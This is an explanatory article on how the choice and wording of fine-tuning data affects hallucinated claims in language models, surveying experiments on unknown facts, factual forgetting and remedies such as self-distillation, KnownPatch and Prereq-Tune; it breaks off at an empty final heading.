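# Designing Fine-Tuning Data to Reduce Fabricated Claims by Language Models

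## What is a fabricated claim, and how can fine-tuning data affect it?

A fabricated claim is a false or ungrounded statement that a language model presents as fact, such as a wrong birthplace, a court case that never happened, or a sales figure attributed to a document that doesn't contain it. Most researchers call this a hallucination, and some call it a confabulation. How often it happens depends partly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The way people choose and word the fine-tuning data can raise or lower the rate of fabricated claims.

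### From text predictor to assistant

Most of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining. Developers start with a network whose weights, its adjustable numbers, are random. They feed it text and adjust the weights slightly so that each next token (a word or piece of a word) becomes more probable. In the sentence "Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District", for example, they raise the probability of "Toledo" given the words before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a model family with fully public training data, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Parametric knowledge is what a model can then state from its weights alone, without documents or search.

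The assistant versions of Olmo 3 go through three more stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example pairs a prompt with an answer, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" with "Punta Gorda", and training raises the probability of that answer. For a prompt x and an answer y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁). The loss has no term for whether the answer is true or whether the model had any basis for it beforehand, so training raises the probability of a false answer in the same way as a true one.

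Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For "Who founded Science of Mind?" the preferred answer might be "Ernest Holmes" and the rejected one "Mary Baker Eddy". Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then trained against its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed both steps. The preferences need not come from people. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, a model with 32 billion parameters (weights) wrote the preferred answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. Those pairs were therefore ranked by which model wrote each answer rather than by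 a fact check.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning needs only prompts and a way to score answers, because the model generates the answers. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) divides the work between a generator, which samples answers, and a trainer, which updates the weights on them. Answers with high scores become more likely. A training example might be "What is 17 × 23?" with a checker that awards 1 for 391 and 0 for anything else.

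All three methods can update every weight or only a small number of new ones. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the standard way to train only new weights, which is to freeze the original model and add pairs of small matrices to its layers. The product of each pair acts as a correction to a frozen matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a pair with an inner dimension of 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The added weights are called a LoRA adapter, and they train on the same examples as a full model would.

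### One word, several meanings

Papers define "hallucination" differently. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) uses the word broadly, for any content that lacks factual support, contradicts itself or conflicts with the available evidence. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so errors about facts the model never knew do not count.

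Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want "hallucination" to mean only confident error. They audited 91 papers with the word in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

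"Confabulation" is also used inconsistently. Some writers use it as a synonym for "hallucination", borrowing the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without any intent to deceive. Kim and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that show no sign of doubt and that persist through every rewording of the question and every change of instructions or sampling settings. If some rewording does correct a confident error, they call it a semantic illusion. Two papers can therefore both report fewer confabulations but have counted different things.

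A fabricated claim is both ungrounded and stated as fact, and these two conditions are easy to confuse. A lucky guess is ungrounded even if it is true, though a test that compares answers with a key will mark it correct. A false sentence that opens with "I'm not sure, but" is not quite a statement of fact.

### Guessing and forgetting

A model asked where the town of Benedict is may answer "Louisiana" because nothing in its weights connects Benedict with Hubbard County. It is guessing at a fact it never learned. A model can also lose facts it did learn. It may correctly place Milan in Italy, but Kaplan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on invented towns, such as "Bergadena, Greece", can make models start to get real cities wrong. They call this factual forgetting, which means that after fine-tuning, a model gives a wrong answer to a question it used to get right. Both failures look the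 same on a test because each is counted as a wrong answer.

Ignorance and forgetting do not respond to the same treatment. The clearest demonstration comes from *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), which compares ignorance with something similar to forgetting, where a model answers wrongly despite knowing the answer. The researchers asked three open models of seven to nine billion parameters trivia questions and collected six answers to each. They classified questions with no correct answers as ignorance. When all six answers were correct, they asked the question again with altered prompts, ranging from a plain request for factual answers to a prompt that included wrong answers to other questions. The models now answered between 4% and 24% of these well-known questions incorrectly. Even the plain request changed one model's answer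 for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

The remedy was a line at the top of the prompt that asked for factual and precise answers regardless of any issues in the text. It corrected 9% to 51% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the question set and the altered prompt. It corrected 0.8% to 3.2% of the errors they made because they didn't know the answer. Part of that gap comes from the test's design, since an altered prompt had caused the first kind of error and another prompt change could reverse its effect. But Kim and colleagues, who re-tested 14 published methods with their own labels, also found that corrective methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

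The same mismatch applies to remedies that act through training. Self-distillation is fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the same model. Kaplan and colleagues used it to keep most old answers intact, but it doesn't correct the guess about Benedict's location, because the earlier copy never had that fact. Refusal training is fine-tuning on examples whose target answer is an abstention. It can teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of "Louisiana", but it can't restore the forgotten fact that Milan is in Italy.

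### Estimating what a model knows

To treat the two failures differently, a researcher has to find out which facts the model had to begin with. A single answer is poor evidence because a model can produce the right name by luck, or miss a fact that it would produce under a slightly different prompt. Researchers therefore usually ask many times and count the correct answers.

The best-known procedure is SLiCK, from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues' *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), a study of Google's PaLM 2-S model. For each question, they built ten prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen questions of the same type and their answers. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, and 16 sampled answers, in which each token is chosen partly at random, for a total of 10 greedy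 and 160 sampled answers per question. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and it was 0 for the greedy answers and 0.5 for the sampled ones. The share of correct answers, which they write as P_Correct, determines which of four categories the question belongs to.

| Category | 10 greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Question from the study (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
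| HighlyKnown | all correct | no condition | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct, not all | no condition | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

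As an invented example, suppose a model is asked "Who designed the Harbour Street bridge?" and gets 0 of 10 greedy answers and 6 of 160 sampled answers right. The question is WeaklyKnown, because having no correct greedy answers rules out HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown, and having some correct sampled answers rules out Unknown. One correct greedy answer under any of the ten prompts would have made it MaybeKnown.

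Gekhman and colleagues count the top three categories as Known, so this question is "known" to a model that gets it wrong 154 times in 160. They reason that even an occasional right answer shows some association between the question and the fact. This standard is generous, so a paper that reports training only on known facts may include facts the model usually gets wrong.

The labels also depend on how many times the researcher asks each question. Kaplan and colleagues ran a version of SLiCK with 20 runs per question. If each run had an independent 3.75% chance of producing the bridge's designer, all 20 would miss with probability 0.9625²⁰, or about 47%, and the WeaklyKnown question would be labeled Unknown. Asking more times can only move questions out of Unknown, so any count of unknown facts is an upper limit. The Unknown label was still mostly accurate in the original study, where no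 model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right after fine-tuning.

A model may have stored a fact that it fails to recall, however. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the passage that originally preceded it, supplied the fact in more than half of its gradable answers out of eight. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models tested, had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet without intermediate reasoning, they failed to recall 25–33% of them when asked without the passage, in varied wordings and in both directions (who played first at this club, and where did this band first play). Wikipedia is a favourable source because developers almost certainly train on it, and smaller models store less. Still, a large model may have stored many of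 the facts that a sampling test marks as Unknown, but fail to recall them with those particular prompts.

These labels depend on the model. For PaLM 2-S, 36% of the questions in the study's source dataset were Unknown and 24% were HighlyKnown, but another model would divide the same questions differently. Removing the facts that one model doesn't know therefore doesn't clean the dataset for another model, and repeating the process requires generating 170 answers per question.

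### Correct, wrong or abstained

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as refusal to answer, and they allow for partial abstention, as in "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be…". Such replies are hard to score. Kim and colleagues classify them as expressed uncertainty, while a program that searches the reply for the right name would mark them correct or wrong.

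Many tests score answers only as correct or incorrect. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* points out that measuring accuracy alone gives a confident error the same score as an appropriately doubtful answer. Counting abstention as a third outcome reveals both this difference and the downside of abstaining. A model that abstains on every question fabricates nothing but is useless. Over-refusal, which means abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly, is a persistent drawback of any method that encourages abstention.

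One result gives the scale. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half Unknown questions and replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". Their accuracy figures imply that wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per hundred test questions, while correct ones fell from 43 to about 36. Some of the new abstentions had displaced right answers. (None of this concerns refusals of dangerous requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. There the model may know the answer perfectly well.)

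### What a data designer can change

An SFT example that answers an Unknown question trains the model to assert something it has no basis for. The person designing the fine-tuning data can delete such an example, rewrite it or leave it in. They can also decide how many abstention examples to include, which questions those examples cover, and how to word them. Finally, they can sort examples by what the model knows or by why a question has no answer, and train on the categories in chosen proportions.

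The number of examples and the number of passes over them also matter, since Gekhman and colleagues found that Unknown examples harm the model mostly in the later passes. The training objective matters too. SFT trains the model to copy whatever answer it is given, DPO requires someone to decide whether "I don't know" is better than a half-right answer, and RL requires a score for each outcome. If the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, as in the multiplication example, abstaining never scores higher than guessing.

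## Why does fine-tuning on new facts cause fabrication, and can this be prevented?

Researchers can now prevent most of the factual forgetting that comes from fine-tuning on new facts, at least in small models. It is less clear whether their methods also stop a model from fabricating answers about facts it never learned.

### The experiment with unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested the common suspicion that training a model to state facts it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. They took questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is and who founded an organisation, and sorted them with SLiCK. They built training sets of a fixed size with different shares of Unknown questions, from none to all. The model, PaLM 2-S, answered from its weights alone. The test questions covered different facts of the same kinds, so the model couldn't pick up the answers during fine-tuning.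 No training answer in this experiment was an abstention, so the model learned to answer every question, and lower test accuracy could stand in for a higher rate of fabricated claims.

Accuracy fell as the share of Unknown questions rose. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether this was simply because sets with more Unknown examples have fewer Known ones. They deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained the model on what was left. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes over the data (epochs), the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy. When they trained for 50 epochs, long enough for the model to reproduce every training answer, accuracy was much lower with the Unknown examples than without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples.

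The timing matters because models learn unknown facts slowly. At the best stopping point, PaLM 2-S had learned most of the Known examples but few of the Unknown ones, so the Unknown ones had done little harm yet. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results after every epoch:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

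Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, half of them Unknown. If the model has learned 450 Known examples and 50 Unknown ones early in training, the formula gives an accuracy of 39.8%. Once it has learned all 1,000, the formula gives 36.4%. Learning the remaining 50 Known examples raises accuracy by about 0.4 points, but learning the remaining 450 Unknown ones lowers it by about 3.7.

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also tested the models on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data. Learning Unknown examples lowered accuracy on these too, but the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

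All of these facts were real. Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented ones but worried that a model might treat them differently. Later researchers mostly accepted that risk, because they could be certain that the model had never seen an invented fact.

### Confident guesses before any fine-tuning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, went furthest in this direction by using only invented training data. They trained a small 44-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 64,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and a university. They could then test the model on people who did not appear in its training data.

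If a model has no information about which university a person attended, and there are 50 equally common universities, it should give each one a probability of 2%, for an average loss of 3.9. Suppose it instead gives one university 60% and divides the rest evenly. If that university is no more likely than the others to be right, the average loss rises to about 4.7. An average loss above 3.9 is therefore a sign of unjustified confidence.

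Zucchet and colleagues found that as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals, it was also overconfident about individuals who weren't in its training data. It was less confident about them than about those in the data, so the two cases were partly distinguishable. Fine-tuning can't be the only source of confident guessing, because this model had not been fine-tuned.

They then fine-tuned the model on new people. Its performance on the original 64,000 collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. In PaLM 2-S the damage came late, and nobody has established why the timing differed. The small model had learned only biographies, which may have made its knowledge of them easier to disrupt.

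Replay, which means mixing old training data into the new, reduced the final loss of old knowledge and helped the model recover, but it didn't prevent the early collapse. The collapse was caused by training on new people rather than by additional training itself. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on people who had appeared only rarely in its earlier training data, there was no such collapse, and its accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

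Zucchet and colleagues also looked for where in the network the damage happens. Models of this type contain attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and hold many of the stored facts. The attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning. A toy network with no attention layers, trained to match 8,192 random keys with values, showed the same collapse and partial benefit from replay. They concluded that new facts mainly corrupt the associations in the feed-forward layers.

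### Habit, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations of why learning new facts leads to wrong answers about old ones.

One possible cause is habit. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 lecture that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a training question about when John Estes was born, with the answer 1987. If the model has never heard of Estes, it can't learn to look up his birth year in its weights. It may instead learn to give a plausible year when asked when an unknown person was born. If habit is the cause, training on unknown facts should lead to about the same amount of fabrication whatever names the facts contain.

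Another explanation is limited capacity. A network has a finite number of weights and can store only so many facts, so new ones may push out old ones. If so, a model should lose facts of all kinds, and lose more of them as the number of new facts grows.

The last explanation is interference. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so changing its answer for one name may also change its answer for a similar one. If so, the damage should fall mainly on old facts that resemble the new ones.

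### Invented towns and random identifiers

Kaplan and colleagues designed an experiment in which these explanations predict different results. They first confirmed the basic effect in Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on HighlyKnown questions held out of training. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts. When they trained on the HighlyKnown questions alone, accuracy ended at 96%.

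They then replaced the Unknown facts with invented ones, all of the form "Which country is X located in?" In half of the experiment, X was a town name built from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena). In the other half, it was a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The answer was always a real country. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the model always learned all of them.

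Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million towns whose labels looked like names, but by 0 to 4 points at every size with random identifiers.

Habit does not easily explain this difference, since both versions train the model equally often to answer questions about places it has never heard of. Capacity does not explain it any better, because a million random identifiers also need storage, yet they displaced very little. Interference does predict the difference. Kaplan and colleagues also varied the answers, using real countries, invented countries and random labels. Name-like towns lowered the score by 38 to 41 points with any of these answers, while random identifiers lowered it by about 4, so interference depends on resemblance between the places in the questions.

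Random identifiers differ from town names in many ways, so comparing only these two extremes can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues therefore made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented town name with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity (1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular) to measure how closely the model's internal representation of each kind matched its representations of real cities. They then trained a model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

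| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Town name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Town name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Town name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The loss rises at each step, so a designer could in principle rank new facts by risk before training on them.

Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also make a model less accurate on similarly worded questions about facts it knows. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on reasoning questions about invented people, such as "Is the number of Hakam Cheng's birth year an odd number?" When the training questions involved unknown people, accuracy on the same task for known people fell by 25.6%, compared with a model trained only on known people.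 Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even, and by only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but very different wording. A designer predicting which answers will become less accurate should therefore consider shared wording before shared subject matter.

### How Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each place x has a key, kₓ, which is the vector that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer y has an output direction, u_y. The memory is a matrix W that adds up one term for every stored fact:

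W = Σ u_(answer to x) kₓᵀ

To answer a question about x, the network gives each candidate answer y the score s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ and picks the answer with the highest score. Once Greece scores higher than Italy for Milan, the network has forgotten that Milan is in Italy.

Now train the network on a new place j with the answer a. One training step changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) kⱼᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently gives them. The step therefore raises the correct answer and lowers whatever the model would have guessed. For an old place h, the score of answer y changes by

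δ_y(h) = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩

The angle brackets denote dot products. The first depends on the answers, and the second is the overlap between the two places. If the places don't overlap, the old score doesn't change.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Italy leads Greece by 0.5 in the scores for Milan. The new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the model currently gives Greece a probability of 10% for Bergadena and Italy 50%. Assume that the answer directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The first dot product is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for Greece and −0.5 for Italy. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an overlap of 0.7 between Bergadena and Milan, one step raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.063 and lowers Italy's by 0.035. Italy's lead shrinks by 0.098, so six such steps would make the model answer "Greece" for Milan. If Bergadena were a random identifier with an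 overlap of 0.1, the lead would shrink by only 0.014 per step, so it would take 36 such steps.

In a real training set, the new towns are in many countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. The remaining effect behaves like a random fluctuation whose size grows with the square root of S, the sum of the squared overlaps between Milan and every new place. Forgetting should therefore be greater when S or the learning rate is high, and less when the old answer started with a large lead.

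The measured similarities don't fit the formula neatly. Random identifiers had an average similarity to real cities of 0.45, so S would be at least 200,000 for a million of them, while it can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 name-like towns. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the towns. Raw cosine similarity evidently overstates how much the identifiers share with city names. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative and claim only that it predicts which kinds of name cause more forgetting, which it does.

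### Guesses about facts the model never knew

This evidence is about forgetting, since every held-out question was HighlyKnown. Kaplan and colleagues show that habit poorly explains why a model starts placing Milan in Greece, but they don't test whether habit explains why a model invents a location for a town absent from its training data.

A model could easily retain what it knew and still become more likely to fabricate. After learning a million random identifiers, a model keeps almost all of its knowledge of real cities, but it has also been trained on a million examples of naming a country for an unfamiliar place. It might then answer more readily when asked about another unfamiliar place. The accuracy figures from Gekhman and colleagues can't show this either, since models usually get Unknown questions wrong both before and after training. A test would have to allow abstention and count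 how often the model still answers.

The habit might also be narrow, with models imitating the answers to unfamiliar training examples only when a new question is unfamiliar too. Fine-tuning would then not affect answers about Milan, but it would still increase fabricated claims about people the model doesn't know. The pretraining result from Zucchet and colleagues suggests that models can learn to guess confidently without fine-tuning, but their biographies always stated every attribute, so their model never saw an example of someone whose birthplace was unknown.

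### Learning new facts without losing old ones

If interference causes the forgetting, a remedy should limit how far new facts disturb the answers to old ones. Self-distillation does this by penalising changes in the model's output probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues first train the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the question format, and then freeze a copy. They continue training on known and unknown facts together with the loss

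L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ L_distill(θ; θ_frozen)

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the average over the training batch of

(τ² ÷ n) Σⱼ KL( softmax(z_frozen,ⱼ ÷ τ) ‖ softmax(z_θ,ⱼ ÷ τ) )

Here z is the set of scores a model assigns to every possible next token at position j, and n is the number of positions. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature τ controls how concentrated the probabilities are on the top candidates. The KL divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as the difference between them increases. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

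With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, kept about 95% accuracy on old facts, compared with about 85% under standard SFT. The benefit was greatest for facts the models had only partly known. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell from 64% to 43% under standard SFT but only to 58% with self-distillation.

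The penalty protects Milan indirectly, since it applies only to questions in the training data and Milan isn't among them. For Bergadena, the frozen copy might divide its probability between Italy, Spain and Greece. The penalty discourages large shifts among those candidates, which are the same shifts that would affect the answer for Milan. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by applying the penalty only to the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the frozen copy at each position. This worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave no benefit.

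They also tried several established ways to limit changes to the weights themselves. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. A distance penalty keeps them close to an earlier copy. Elastic weight consolidation does the same, but gives more protection to weights estimated to be more important to old knowledge. They also trained a LoRA adapter. The results below are for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with each method at its best setting.

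| Method | Old facts answered correctly | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA adapter | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Training on known facts only | 95.8% | none in the data |

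Making the weight penalties stronger didn't solve the problem. With a much stronger penalty, elastic weight consolidation preserved 86.9% of old facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. This fits the memory model above, because a weight penalty limits the size of every change regardless of which old facts it affects.

A different kind of solution is to freeze the feed-forward layers and train only the attention layers. The model then learns to answer in the right format while learning almost none of the new facts, which suits a designer who wants to teach a task and regards any new facts in the data as accidental. Training only the feed-forward layers caused nearly the same amount of forgetting as standard SFT. Across all the combinations of layers that Kaplan and colleagues tried, the model forgot old facts roughly in proportion to how many new ones it learned. The choice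 of layers may need care, however. For the larger models, Kaplan and colleagues report that training the full attention block wasn't restrictive enough, and that they had to train just one of its weight matrices.

Removing unknown facts from the data preserved the most HighlyKnown answers, but it lowered accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions from about 16% to about 5%. Under standard SFT, accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions stayed near 14%.

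### A test on ordinary instruction data

Few real training sets consist of questions about where towns are, so Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers in which facts appear only in passing. They measured factual accuracy on 229 questions that the model had known well. They also had a larger model judge the quality of the small model's answers to 200 instructions by comparing them with reference answers.

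| Model | Factual accuracy at the end | Answers preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Standard SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The ranking agrees with the controlled experiments, but the differences are small. Standard SFT ended about six questions below the original model. Kaplan and colleagues report a larger drop of 7.4 points because they measure from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any of the three runs, which standard SFT reached after its third epoch. Stopping there would have beaten both remedies on factual accuracy, which supports the advice from Gekhman and colleagues to stop early. However, the judge's preferences favoured a fourth epoch, by which time accuracy had fallen to 80.3%. The judge's scores show no obvious harm to answer quality from self-distillation, but the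 apparent improvement may be chance, since the unmodified model's score varied by 2 points between runs.

### Finishing with known facts

KnownPatch, the method from Dang and colleagues, changes only the order of the data. The designer trains the model on the new material first and adds a small number of known facts at the end.

Dang and colleagues ran experiments on 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B the facts about 2,000 of them, so they could treat those facts as known. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes. When the birth years in the fine-tuning data belonged to unknown people and everything else was known, accuracy on known people's birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by only 1 to 3 points.

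This happened after three epochs, earlier than the damage in PaLM 2-S, and the arrangement of the data probably contributed. When Dang and colleagues kept some known birth years in the training set, accuracy fell slowly at first as they added unknown ones. When they removed all the known birth years, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. A training set with few unknown facts can therefore still be risky if all its examples of one kind of question use unknown facts.

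Their test of KnownPatch used the worst case, in which all the new material was unknown. They added known facts at the end of training, amounting to 5%, 10% or 20% of the total training data, and compared the result with a model trained on the same examples in shuffled order. With 20%, accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and accuracy on real questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, was slightly higher than that model's. Even 5% worked much better at the end than when shuffled in.

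This partly explains why mixing in known facts often works less well than hoped. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, half of the training data was HighlyKnown, and the model still lost 15 points. KnownPatch also does more than remind the model of particular facts. When the final examples left out one attribute entirely, the model still recovered much of its accuracy on that attribute.

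The evidence that putting known facts last helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. Dang and colleagues think that these final examples restore the model's attention to the name in the question. They found that training on unknown people reduces this attention, and that accuracy tends to fall with it. When they added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original state, accuracy recovered substantially on both the affected attribute and the real questions. But on the real questions, attention to names fell even further while accuracy improved, so attention to the name can't be the whole explanation. Zucchet and colleagues also found stable attention patterns in their own, much smaller model.

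### Learning the facts separately from the task

The other remedies let one set of weights learn the facts and the task together and then try to limit the damage. Prereq-Tune, from Liu and colleagues, uses two LoRA adapters instead. Suppose the task is to write short biographies, and the training data includes one of John Estes, whom the model doesn't know. The designer first breaks the biography into separate statements, such as "John Estes was born in 1987", and paraphrases each one several times. Training then has two steps:

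1. Train a knowledge adapter on the statements, with the original model frozen.
2. Freeze the knowledge adapter as well, and train a skill adapter to write the biographies.

By the second step, the model already has the facts about Estes, so the skill adapter can learn to find the birth year in the weights and put it into a sentence, rather than learn to produce one from nothing. The designer then removes the knowledge adapter and keeps the skill adapter. If θ₀ is the original weights, the model trains as θ₀ + knowledge + skill and runs as θ₀ + skill.

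Since the knowledge adapter is temporary, its facts can be fictional. Liu and colleagues invent a person called Avery Linwood and train one knowledge adapter that contains only her birth year and another that contains only her birthplace. They use the same prompt with each adapter, asking for a biography of Linwood. The correct biography depends on which adapter is present, so the skill adapter can't succeed by memorising an answer and has to use what is in the weights at the time. Real people wouldn't work, because the original model might still contain a fact that the designer removed from the adapter.

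The skill adapter could learn to rely on the knowledge adapter and fail without it, but Liu and colleagues report that the skill adapter transfers to the model's original knowledge. They also report that Prereq-Tune beats earlier methods on biographies, medical summaries and short factual questions.

The choice between these methods depends on what should happen to the new facts. Self-distillation keeps them, along with nearly all of the old ones, but it requires running a second copy of the model during training. KnownPatch needs no new loss or extra model, only some facts that the model already knows. Prereq-Tune discards the new facts by default, so it suits a designer who wants to teach a task. Its data takes the most work to prepare.

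Prereq-Tune is also the most direct attempt to stop a model from guessing about facts it never knew. Liu and colleagues describe an extension in which some fictional facts get few paraphrases or none, so that the knowledge adapter doesn't learn them properly. The model is then trained to answer "I don't know" to any question that depends on those facts. Using fictional facts lets the designer choose which ones the model lacks, instead of having to estimate gaps in its knowledge of real facts by sampling its answers.

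## Should training answers contain only what the model already knows?

Limiting training answers to what a model already knows reduces fabricated claims, but usually also makes the model leave out some true ones. How many it leaves out depends on how the designer estimates the model's knowledge and on whether they remove whole examples, single claims, or everything after the first mistake.

### Answers from a larger model

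Many small models learn from answers that larger models wrote. The larger model knows more, so some of its answers contain facts that the small one lacks. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether this mismatch leads to more wrong answers. They used two versions of LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and a public set of trivia questions. Each model answered the training questions. Wee and Baghdadi kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the smaller model on one set of answers or the other and tested it on about 17,500 new questions. These are the averages over five epochs:

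| Source of the training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7-billion-parameter model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13-billion-parameter model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Correct and wrong answers each rose by 787, which more than doubled the number of wrong answers. Only half of the additional answers were right, compared with 91% of the answers the model gave when it learned from its own answers.

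The experiment doesn't fully isolate the mismatch. Whenever only the larger model could answer a question, its answer replaced an "I don't know". The training set therefore gained unfamiliar facts and lost abstentions, and either change could make a model guess more. Deleting those questions from both sets would separate the two effects.

### The model's own answers

A simple way to avoid the mismatch is to let the model write its own training answers. A pretrained model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the designer first shows it a few questions with answers and then asks the new question.

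HALT, introduced in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026), is one method that starts this way. Before testing the full method, Franzmeyer and colleagues measured how much correctness a model loses by learning from its own answers instead of reference answers. They fine-tuned four open models on mathematics, medical questions and coding. When the models learned from the best of five self-written answers to each question, average correctness was only 1.7 to 3.7 points lower than with reference answers. However, choosing the best of five still requires a reference answer for comparison.

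Training a model on its own answers doesn't necessarily make it more truthful. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, replicated an earlier method, FLAME, which uses the model's own answers for questions that need factual knowledge and human-written answers for everything else. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on 3,468 examples from OASST1, a crowdsourced collection of conversations. When the model then wrote biographies, evidence supported 34.0% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after training on only the human-written answers. A pretrained model's answers also contain fabrications, which FLAME adds to the training data.

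### One biography under each method

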